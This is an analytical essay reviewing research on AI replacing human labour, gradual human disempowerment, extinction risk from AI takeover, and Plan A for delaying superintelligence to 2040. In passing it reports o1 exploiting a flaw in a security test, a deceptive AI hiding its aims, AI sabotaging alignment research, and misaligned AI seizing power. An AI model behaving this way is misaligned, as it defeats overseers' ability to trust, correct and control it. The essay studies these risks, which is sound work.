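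In this model, wages end up at the value of the computing power that would replace the worker, just as the six minutes of AI time set the limit in the example. The supplementary jobs that stay entirely human do so because they pay less than this. If they paid more, firms would automate them.

Labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero as computing power grows. If Q is the available computing power and H is the amount needed to replace all human work, labour's share can be no higher than H/(Q + H). That is at most a half when Q equals H, and at most 1 per cent when Q is 99 times H. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain does 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and puts all the world's computers together at about 10²¹, using a figure from 2023. The computers therefore matched between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. Even with the lowest estimate for the brain, computing power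 would have to grow about 80,000-fold to match eight billion people. More efficient software could reduce that figure considerably, but labour's share would not fall to zero as soon as AI could do every human job.

Workers can still earn a good income from a small share of a vast economy. Restrepo argues that in a competitive market total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In an extension of the model where AI also does scientific research, his equations imply that wages keep rising as technology improves, even while labour's share falls to zero. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) find a milder version of this in the past, estimating that labour's falling share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

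But the AI-free zone would need land and energy, and the owners of AI might outbid it for both. Restrepo concedes this, but expects AI to increase the supply. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett argues instead that scarce land and energy will probably lower wages in the long run. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will crash below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He doesn't think people would starve, and in *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect them to prosper on other income, such as investment returns. That depends on who owns the machines and whether everyone else has any influence over the owners.

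Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise a different doubt in *Discussion*. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation and might lose from further automation. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

Restrepo's title refers to a loss that wages don't measure. If half of all workers stopped working, today's economy would collapse, but the one he describes would hardly be affected. People in that economy could all have jobs, many of them much like today's, and AI would still have replaced them in the sense that nobody needed their work.

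### Jobs that law or customers keep human

Some customers want a person and not just a result. Thompson and colleagues give the example of spectators, who pay to see athletes struggle. The same is true of professional chess. Restrepo thinks enough computing power could overcome most such preferences. He imagines an AI therapist as skilled as the best in the world, always available and never tired, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human one. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best medical care because it lacked the human touch.

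He is probably right about the sick child, because the parents want a cure. The argument doesn't work for sport, and therapy may lie somewhere in between. Thompson and colleagues note that as people get richer, they spend more of their money on things like health care, education and entertainment. If they also prefer people to provide these, human work could keep a sizeable share of the economy, but if that preference fades as they get used to machines, human work could dwindle to sport, live music and a few luxuries. We don't know which will happen, because people haven't yet had the choice at prices that would test their preference.

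The law can also reserve work for people. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, so its petrol stations still employ attendants. *Water Above the Ocean* expects the Teamsters, the American lorry drivers' union, to resist self-driving vehicles, and the American Medical Association to resist the replacement of doctors for much longer. It describes both efforts as harmful, and resistance to self-driving cars as deadly. The public might turn against such laws for the same reasons. The laws are easiest to keep where the work has to happen locally, as it does at a petrol station, because a software company or a film studio can move to a country that lets machines do everything.

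*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes Restrepo's conclusion that nobody would miss human workers. It argues that the scarce resource will be people's capacity to check what AI has done, and that people will still set AI's aims, verify its work and take legal liability for it. Liability seems likely to stay with people the longest, because a court needs somebody to hold responsible. Checking is more likely to be taken over, since AI may learn to check other AI more reliably than people can. People could then be well paid to sign for work they don't understand, but they would have little real part in it.

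### How much depends on the last few tasks

The disagreement among economists is largely about tasks that machines might never take over, even if these are few. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat tasks as links in a chain, so that the weakest limits the whole. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, output would be multiplied by

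(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. They set σ at 0.3, which means not very easily. Infinitely good software, at 2 per cent of the American economy, would then raise output by less than 1 per cent. Infinitely good machines for a third of the economy, roughly what goes to pay for cognitive work, would raise it by less than a fifth.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the long run. If machines eventually do everything, all income goes to the owners of capital, as in Restrepo's model. If 3 per cent of tasks always need a person, nearly all income goes to the people doing those tasks, because the machines' products become so plentiful that they cost next to nothing. If machines improve at their historical pace, economic growth looks identical in these two futures for about 75 years. Decades of steady automation would therefore be poor evidence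 about which future to expect.

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Their timing is open to dispute. In their simulation where all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches nearly 10 per cent a year by 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Given how fast AI is now improving, the faster simulation looks more relevant than the one based on history. However, the speed of automation doesn't determine whether people will keep any tasks in the end.

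Other models' results also depend on their assumptions about the hardest tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that wages may rise for ever if there are always enough harder tasks that machines cannot yet do, but collapse if human tasks have a maximum difficulty and machines reach it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds that human labour persists, however much computing power there is, if even one essential physical task cannot be automated. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by contrast, the economy becomes fully automated in the limit.

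Believers in full automation have a good objection to models in which people keep some tasks. Brains and hands are physical systems, so a machine that does whatever they do must be possible, and if AI progress has no end, somebody will eventually build it. This argument is strong for any task where only the result matters. It makes an infinite α, which would mean that no amount of computing can do the task, look implausible outside sport and similar activities.

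A machine that can do a job may still cost more than a person. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of visual tasks that AI could already do, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. General-purpose AI may well become cheaper than people sooner than that, since firms no longer have to build a separate system for each task. Even so, full automation requires falling costs, capable robots and lawmakers who allow it, as well as more capable AI, and the trend in AI's abilities is direct evidence only that AI will become more capable. That trend strongly supports the prediction that machines will take over most of today's computer work. It is much less certain that they will take over all work, and even full automation could leave people with jobs, at wages that depend on the price of computing, land and energy.

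## Degree of replacement: influence and survival

Even if people lost all their paid work, they might still run their societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-developed reason to doubt this. It argues that people have influence over economies, states and cultures largely because these systems depend on them, and that this influence will fade as the dependence does, even if no AI rebels.

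### How lost work could become lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that large institutions currently serve people fairly well. People steer these institutions partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because an institution that can't function without people has to keep them alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. This unintended influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

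Workers spend their wages, so companies make what workers want. If AI does the work, wages shrink as a share of income and companies have less reason to cater to workers. Companies would also hand over more decisions about investment and purchasing to AI, because a firm that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't.

States depend on people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out orders, and people can refuse. The paper compares a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which gets its money from oil or another resource and so has less reason to consult its taxpayers. Troops may also refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated police would remove that check on rulers.

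Culture has also depended on people to write songs and pass on beliefs. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to disappear with them. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such a belief regardless of what it did to its human followers.

When people lose influence in one system, they can lose it faster in the others. A company that grows rich by automating can pay for lobbying and friendly media, which help pass laws that favour more automation. Measures that reduce the problem in one system can also add to it in another. A state income funded by taxing AI, which Borretti doubts would last, would replace lost wages but leave people dependent on the state.

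Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today while holding a shrinking share of wealth and influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer reliably get what they need, including food and land.

### Whether rights depend on usefulness

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that democracy spread through competition more than moral progress, because countries that educated and empowered their citizens had stronger economies and armies. If he is right, AI that could produce goods and fight wars would remove much of the reason for democracy.

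According to a related theory, rulers share power because they fear revolt. In the model in *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), an elite gives the majority just enough to deter an uprising. But the danger of revolt comes and goes, so the elite can easily break a promise made during a crisis once the crisis has passed. Giving people the vote makes the promise harder to break. The paper cites a study of Europe between 1820 and 1938, which found that governments tended to extend the vote when the threat of revolution was high.

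This theory can support either side. An army of obedient machines might permanently remove the threat of revolt, and with it the elite's reason to share anything. But voting rights exist to make the bargain outlast the threat, and they might do so again. The theory also doesn't explain every extension of the vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after a large petition, when there was no prospect of revolution.

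The argument about taxes is easier to check with numbers. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the budget of a government that taxes wages more heavily than capital. Suppose the rates are 30 per cent on wages and 15 per cent on capital income. If wages fall from 60 to 30 per cent of national income, tax revenue falls from 24 to 19.5 per cent of national income, and capital's share of that revenue rises from a quarter to more than half. In the paper's baseline case, automation also raises wages, which makes public services more expensive because they employ many people and are slow to automate.

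A government in this position would need the owners of capital more and workers less, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. But the model covers budgets, not political power, and a government can take money from people without obeying them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and still is, which counts against any simple rule that resource wealth destroys democracy. However, Norwegian workers still pay a great deal of tax, so Norway's example doesn't show what happens when a state doesn't need its workers at all.

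Autor and Kausik report that labour's share of income in the United States fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, although Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share as remarkably stable. Americans kept the vote throughout this period, but workers still received more than half of national income, so this is weak evidence of what would happen if they received almost none.

Pensioners, children and people who live on investments already keep their rights while producing little. A defender of the thesis can answer that these groups live among workers who have reasons to protect them. Children have working parents, and most workers expect to grow old. Work also limits the harm a bad government can do, since someone who loses their savings but can still earn a wage won't starve. If everyone lived on a pension or dividends, nobody would have this protection.

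That answer is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out why governments are so reluctant to cut pensions. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and politicians fear losing their votes. Votes evidently have some power of their own, as long as the people or machines that carry out the government's orders accept the election result.

### Owners and their AI advisers

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing. If AI systems own nothing, all the income that used to go to wages goes to the people who own capital. If AI systems do earn wages, their owners can make more copies until those wages fall to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. People could also have AI invest for them.

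Davidson accepts that most people might lose their influence, since most own little capital, but he doubts that everyone would. The heads of the leading states and AI companies are few enough to reach agreements, and if their AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what these people want, the systems could truthfully warn them well before they lost control. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

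The difference matters for the claim that AI will replace humanity. If a few hundred people owned the machines and gave the orders, almost everyone would be disempowered, but humans would still be in charge, though that may not reassure people who fear disempowerment.

One reply to Davidson concerns his assumption that AI systems will own nothing. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of company that would make AI agents legally accountable, suggests that an owner might willingly let a successful AI use some company assets for its own goals, as a form of salary. The paper also says that remedies for wider disempowerment would have to be political. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes a future in which people keep the vote and their formal authority while automated processes take over the real decisions.

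Ownership may also stop giving people control. Duvenaud points to kings and aristocrats who once owned nearly everything and still lost power. Britain's tax authority, for instance, collects money in the name of a king who has no say in how the government spends it. But Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was executed in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of power. The later history fits Duvenaud's point better. No monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, and the power to do so fell out of use without another civil war.

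Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that giving everyone a loyal AI would help less than it seems to, because corporations and states would have AI too. He supposes, purely for illustration, that individuals now have 60 per cent of the world's capacity to pursue goals, while corporations and states have 20 per cent each. If AI tripled the capacity of individuals but increased that of corporations and states tenfold, the individuals' share would fall to 31 per cent (180 out of 580), even though every one of them had become more capable. If AI helped everyone equally, the share would stay at 60 per cent. The result therefore depends on who gains most, which nobody has measured.

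Davidson also tries to make the best case against his own view, and finds it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Their systems don't seek power, but they aren't fully truthful or loyal either. Businesses profit by letting these systems pursue their own aims, and people adopt beliefs that justify this. Those who object use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. This scenario requires AI to stay somewhat misaligned for a long time. Davidson thinks that may be unstable, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment and would probably either solve the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

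### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out conflict. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each loss worse, but he says they ignore feedback that would slow the process. People who see their influence disappearing may organise against it, and different countries may take different paths. He expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the AI arrives.

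His criticism makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win, and he doesn't estimate how strong it would be. Duvenaud does discuss opposition in his interview. He expects citizens without work to turn to activism as their only remaining way to exert influence, but fears that democracies that tolerate millions of full-time activists will fall behind governments that restrict civil liberties. If so, people would do better to resist early, while strikes can still stop factories and soldiers can still refuse orders.

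Another critique, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues overestimate today's institutions, and questions whether these serve people well enough for the usual corrections to work. If voters already struggle to notice when institutions fail them, they have less to lose than the thesis implies and are also less likely to stop the decline.

Showing that people could lose their influence permanently requires more evidence than showing that they could begin to lose it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that people who survive are permanently disempowered when they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. So a firm or a city that can still withdraw an AI's authority has not lost its influence for good. Duvenaud himself does not regard the outcome as settled. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming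 obsolete?* summarises an article in which he proposes tracking and regulating AI's influence, helping people to organise, and learning how to steer civilisation better.

### From lost influence to extinction

People who have lost their influence survive only if whoever holds power, or the way the economy works, leaves them enough to live on. Kulveit and colleagues think that sufficiently severe disempowerment could end in extinction even if nobody intended it, because AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy or damage the environment people need.

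An optimist can reply that keeping humanity alive would cost a very advanced civilisation almost nothing. The Sun shines in every direction, and Earth catches only the light that falls on its disc. With R as Earth's radius (6.4 million metres) and d as its distance from the Sun (150 billion metres), that share is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in two billion. A civilisation that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and hardly notice the difference.

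Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts this figure but not the conclusion. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he compares the request to asking Bernard Arnault, then worth about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but his wealth gives him no reason to pay. Likewise, an AI that cared nothing for people would have no reason to leave the gap open, since closing it would provide slightly more energy. Trade wouldn't save people either, because the AI would gain more from using the sunlight than from anything they could offer in exchange.

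Yudkowsky expects an AI to want all the sunlight because companies train their systems to persist with hard problems and replace the ones that give up easily. He cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. The program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, so the model found a flaw in the test, started the program and had it print the answer. This is good evidence that training produces persistence on a task, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy, since o1 was only trying to finish the test.

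Both sides agree that an AI would need some wish to keep humans alive, even if doing so took few resources. They disagree about how likely an AI is to have even a faint wish. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful because AI systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, which might leave them with at least the sort of concern that would stop most people from letting a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out.

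Soares adds that killing people might be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building a rival AI. A reply posted under *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make humanity harmless using much less than a trillionth of its resources. That seems right for an AI in complete control, but a weaker one still fighting for power might find mass killing useful.

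Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI seized effectively all power. Greenblatt thinks that protecting people would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that a small motive would be enough at about 80 per cent, so the chance of both is roughly 70 per cent (0.85 × 0.8). After allowing for stronger motives and for AI that doesn't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 15 per cent chance that industrial expansion causes extinction. Adding smaller chances that the AI wants people dead or wipes them out while seizing power brings the total chance of extinction to about 25 per cent.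 Averaging across the possibilities, he expects about half of all people to die.

These are guesses, as Greenblatt says, and the 85 per cent chance of even slight concern matters most. A reader who commented on the post put it at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. With 12 per cent instead, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough drops from about 70 per cent to about 10. Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that reader. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", but say they don't mean the book's title as a claim of complete certainty.

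How much AI systems would give up by sparing people also depends on when they do it and whether they have rivals. The figure of one part in two billion is Earth's share of the Sun's output, but no civilisation can yet collect more than a tiny fraction of that output. Farming now takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, so an AI economy still confined to Earth would give up much more by leaving people their fields. Greenblatt allows that a small motive to spare people might fail if many AI systems were racing to expand and any that spared people fell behind. The gradual scenario is more like that race than like a single secure ruler with the resources of the whole solar system. However, it also gives people more time to act, and they may still have property and laws to defend themselves with.

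### Cases that separate the degrees

In eighteenth-century Britain, many landowners lived on rent, did no paid work and sat in Parliament. A whole population could live somewhat like this if its citizens owned the machines, elected the government and could rely on automated police and soldiers to obey the law. People would still govern even if no jobs were left. This arrangement would depend heavily on enforcement, as it did for the landowners, who controlled the local courts and could make their tenants pay.

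People can also live well without governing. Hong Kong grew rich under governors appointed by London, whom its residents could not vote out. An AI government might give people good health, long lives, plenty of money and free choice in their private affairs, and still decide everything that affected society as a whole. People would be disempowered but nowhere near extinct. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, point out that people could also lose control without AI gaining it. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which AI could destroy by disrupting human plans enough. If automated fraud and cyberattacks left every government unable to collect taxes or keep the power on, people would have lost control and nothing would have replaced them.

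Whether people have been replaced is harder to judge when they govern but machines do most of the thinking. Ministers already rely on officials who know far more than they do, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, argues that deferring to AI is not in itself disempowering. By Chin and colleagues' definition, a parliament could remain in control while AI drafted every law, if its members could change their aims and see the results change too. They would need to understand enough to notice when the AI had not followed those aims.

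That understanding may fade with disuse. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a study of doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After the doctors had worked with AI for twelve weeks, their detection rate without it was 21 per cent lower than before. The paper's mathematical model predicts that skill collapses suddenly once AI passes a certain level of ability, but that people would keep most of their skill if they did a fifth of their tasks unaided. Nobody has tested that figure on a government, though a parliament could do so by drafting every fifth bill itself.

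## Timing: the difference between eventually and soon

Even if AI were certain to take over governing society eventually, that could happen in 2035 or in the year 35,000. People who argue for building superintelligence quickly often ignore the difference. Borretti describes someone who thinks humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence a million years from now, and concludes that we should build superintelligent AI today. He compares this to saying, "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?"

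The comparison works because someone who is certain to die still has the time before death, which most people value and can use. It doesn't show that waiting is always right. Someone with a bad tooth that will eventually have to come out may be wise to have it out this week, but only because it would get worse in the meantime. Likewise, anyone who wants superintelligence soon has to show that waiting would do harm, and the claim that it will come eventually doesn't show that.

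Borretti also describes AI executives who reason that superintelligence is inevitable and coming soon, so they had better build it first. The claim that it is coming soon needs evidence about the next few years in particular.

### Why "eventually" can seem certain

The best argument that replacement will happen eventually is mathematical. An event's hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate of AI taking over government is a constant h, the chance that people still govern after t years is

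exp(−ht)

At a risk of 1 per cent a year (h = 0.01), the chance that people still control government is about 37 per cent after a century and 0.005 per cent after a thousand years. People could be careful enough to get safely through almost any year and still lose control in the end. So believing in eventual replacement only requires thinking that people might fail to be careful enough in any year, not that they are reckless.

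An event with the same chance of happening every year is certain to happen eventually, but may still be unlikely to happen soon. If the chance of AI taking over government were 0.01 per cent a year, it would be certain to do so eventually, but the chance of it happening in the next ten years would be only 0.1 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, the ten-year chance would be nearly 10 per cent.

If the hazard rate falls fast enough, replacement is not certain even in the long run. When the rate changes over time, the chance that people still govern is exp(−H), where H is the total hazard accumulated up to that point. The table compares three hazard rates that all start at 1 per cent a year.

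| Hazard rate after t years | People still govern after 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (constant) | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 1/(100 + t) (falls slowly) | 91% | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.01·exp(−0.02t) (falls fast) | 91% | 65% | 61% | 61% |

The fast-falling hazard halves about every 35 years. Its total over all future time is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, so the chance that people never lose control of government to AI is exp(−0.5), or about 61 per cent. The slow-falling hazard also approaches zero, but its total grows without limit, so people are certain to lose control eventually.

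These rates are illustrations, not estimates. After ten years the three results differ by less than one percentage point, so we could hardly tell from a decade of experience which was right. Anyone who calls replacement certain in the long run is assuming that the danger will never fade, or will fade only slowly, even in the distant future, and needs a reason to think so.

### What could change the hazard

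The philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential security" to mean a state in which the risk of humanity losing its long-term potential is low and stays low. Some economic models suggest that humanity could reach it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggested in 2020 that we live in a "time of perils", in which we can already build technologies that could destroy us but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. If he is right, the risk should fall as people get richer, provided they survive until then.

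Solving the alignment problem could lower the hazard of an AI takeover for a very long time, because developers could copy a method that worked. But the method would have to keep working on more capable systems, and every developer would have to use it. It would do less to prevent people from deliberately handing government over to AI, and might even encourage them to do so, since people tend to delegate more to systems they trust.

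International agreements can lower the hazard while they last. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives two examples of how long they might last. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. An AI treaty with a constant 5 per cent annual hazard of collapse would have a 61 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty. To reduce the danger permanently, people would have to keep renewing the treaty or use the time to achieve something more durable.

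Artificial general intelligence (AGI) might make institutions far more durable. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI could make it possible to prevent the disruptions that have made institutions unstable in the past, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological or social changes that favour new values. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares an AGI-enforced constitution to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to give binding rulings on what they meant. Such a constitution could operate indefinitely. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists the creation of AGI-enforced institutions among the events fairly likely to happen within our lifetimes.

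A constitution that reserved government for people might bring the hazard close to zero. But the same technology could make government by AI, or by one dictator, just as permanent. The constitution may be the most reliable protection against losing government to AI, but an AI with the final say on what it means would already hold some of the authority that people were trying to keep.

The hazard could also rise as dangerous systems need less computing power. Alexander points out that agreements between rivals who don't trust each other would stop working once a university's computers were enough for such a system, because anyone could hide a few machines.

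### A plan to wait until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the most detailed plan so far for delaying superintelligence. *AI 2040* presents the plan, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. It is written as a story in which the United States and China agree to slow down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

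Under the agreement, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make. They also trace existing chips, most of which sit in data centres too large to hide. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The new and traced chips all go to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can see what the other is doing, so neither government has to trust the other. The project calculates that a secret programme using the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

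The two countries then set a limit on how capable AI may be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI reaches about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while other AI systems watch them and report anything suspicious to people.

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo says the delay should give developers time to halt and restart training, which they may have to do several times. They cannot count on fixing problems as they appear, because a deceptive AI might hide its true aims until it was too late to stop it. He thinks a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers alone, but finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion honest AI researchers of human ability, each thinking a hundred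 times faster than a person. The delay would also let other companies and countries catch up, so that no single company or government had an overwhelming lead.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues are trying to delay superintelligence and the loss of control that might follow it. They are not trying to delay automation, and their plan would not do much to delay the replacement of workers. In the story, only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37, and the rest live on a "citizen's dividend".

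Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the people behind the plan as believing that superintelligence can be slowed but not prevented. Yet the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, and Alexander, who wrote parts of it, would wait until 2100 if necessary. He still wants to use the agreement within a decade or two, because it might collapse, hidden projects might catch up, or another disaster such as nuclear war might happen first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt with no target date. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until development could proceed safely. People would keep the AI they already use.

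Plan A gives its plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Governments have taken some small steps. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two countries would begin talks by November. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, but Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, Euronews, 2026). The US Treasury secretary said afterwards that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). This falls far short of inspecting each other's data centres, but it shows that the two rivals can agree on something.

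A consultant whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise the plan objects that its optimism is selective, because in the story the American government makes only good decisions while other governments behave realistically. Readers therefore cannot tell whether 2040 is the authors' ideal date or the latest they consider politically possible. The consultant wanted to remove every date after the agreement begins, because the pace should depend on how alignment research goes and what citizens vote for. The last steps, including one that gives AI lasting authority, take only about two years, which is too fast for most people to understand them and consent. Advocates of a longer delay may also be taken less seriously if even a group known for its warnings recommends 2040.

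This is a good objection to the date, but the chip controls and inspections could work with a later date or none. The consultant also questions whether such a plan is needed. Fear of disruption at home might make both governments cautious, whereas constant talk of a race could help start one. AI's practical effects have also lagged behind its test scores, so superintelligence might transform the world more slowly than the authors expect. Kokotajlo replies that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than he predicted, and that speeding up AI research is itself a practical effect. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, which supports his second point but doesn't show how quickly the rest of the economy would change.

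### How a delay could backfire

A pause can make the eventual danger worse if the ingredients of superintelligence accumulate during it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares Plan A to halting a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry wood. The plan holds back software but lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year without that growth could take about two weeks (365/5² ≈ 15 days). In 2040 it could take less than a day (365/5⁴ ≈ 0.6 days).

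The plan would make the extra computing power easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's without attacking its homeland. Chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving messages from the rival country.

Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops both sides from attacking. Here, the same fear would discourage a government from punishing a cheat, because it would lose its own data centres in return. Within days or even hours, it might also have to destroy its chip factories and robots, and with them much of its economy.

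Whether Plan A is worth this risk depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 50 per cent without the agreement, 15 per cent if the agreement holds, and 80 per cent if it collapses. The agreement then lowers the overall risk if its chance of holding is above about 46 per cent. If someone instead puts the three risks at 10, 3 and 80 per cent, that threshold rises to about 91 per cent. People who give the agreement the same chance of holding could therefore still disagree about whether to sign it.

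Forethought suggests pausing hardware growth instead and letting software improve slowly. A government can add chips later much more easily than it can persuade anyone to destroy them. But a secret project can steal software more easily than hardware, and a larger, simpler AI may be easier to supervise than a smaller, more ingenious one. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one supporter of hardware limits guessed that such limits alone could gain 15 to 30 years. Another commenter feared that somebody would discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on a modest amount of hardware, which inspectors of large data centres would miss.

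### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, and if he is right, a ten-year delay could result in up to 620 million deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a risky operation and the danger of going without it.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years. If building it has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy when

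(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. But the calculation compares building superintelligence now only with never building it. It also treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as good as a 40-year one, although few people would accept an even chance of death to double the time they have left. In later models, Bostrom allows for such caution and for safety research that lowers the risk over time. The best delay is then usually between zero and several years. It is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is fast and nearly useless if it is very slow.

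For many of these cases, Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. The pause comes then because researchers can learn more from the real system than from its predecessors. Plan A includes a similar pause near human level, but with a much slower approach and a longer wait.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper considers only the interests of people now alive, and Bostrom says in the forum discussion under it that this is not the standard he would endorse all things considered. In his preface on the same forum, he warns that he has left out how to minimise existential risk. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays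 could be worthwhile if they made humanity's survival more likely.

An example shows how much the choice of standard matters. Suppose superintelligence would now have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and each year of research cuts that risk by a tenth, so the first year of waiting lowers it by one percentage point. In Bostrom's model people die at a constant 2.5 per cent a year (1/40), so waiting would leave them worse off. But that rate is too high for the near future, because 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. At the lower rate, the best delay is about three years even for people now alive.

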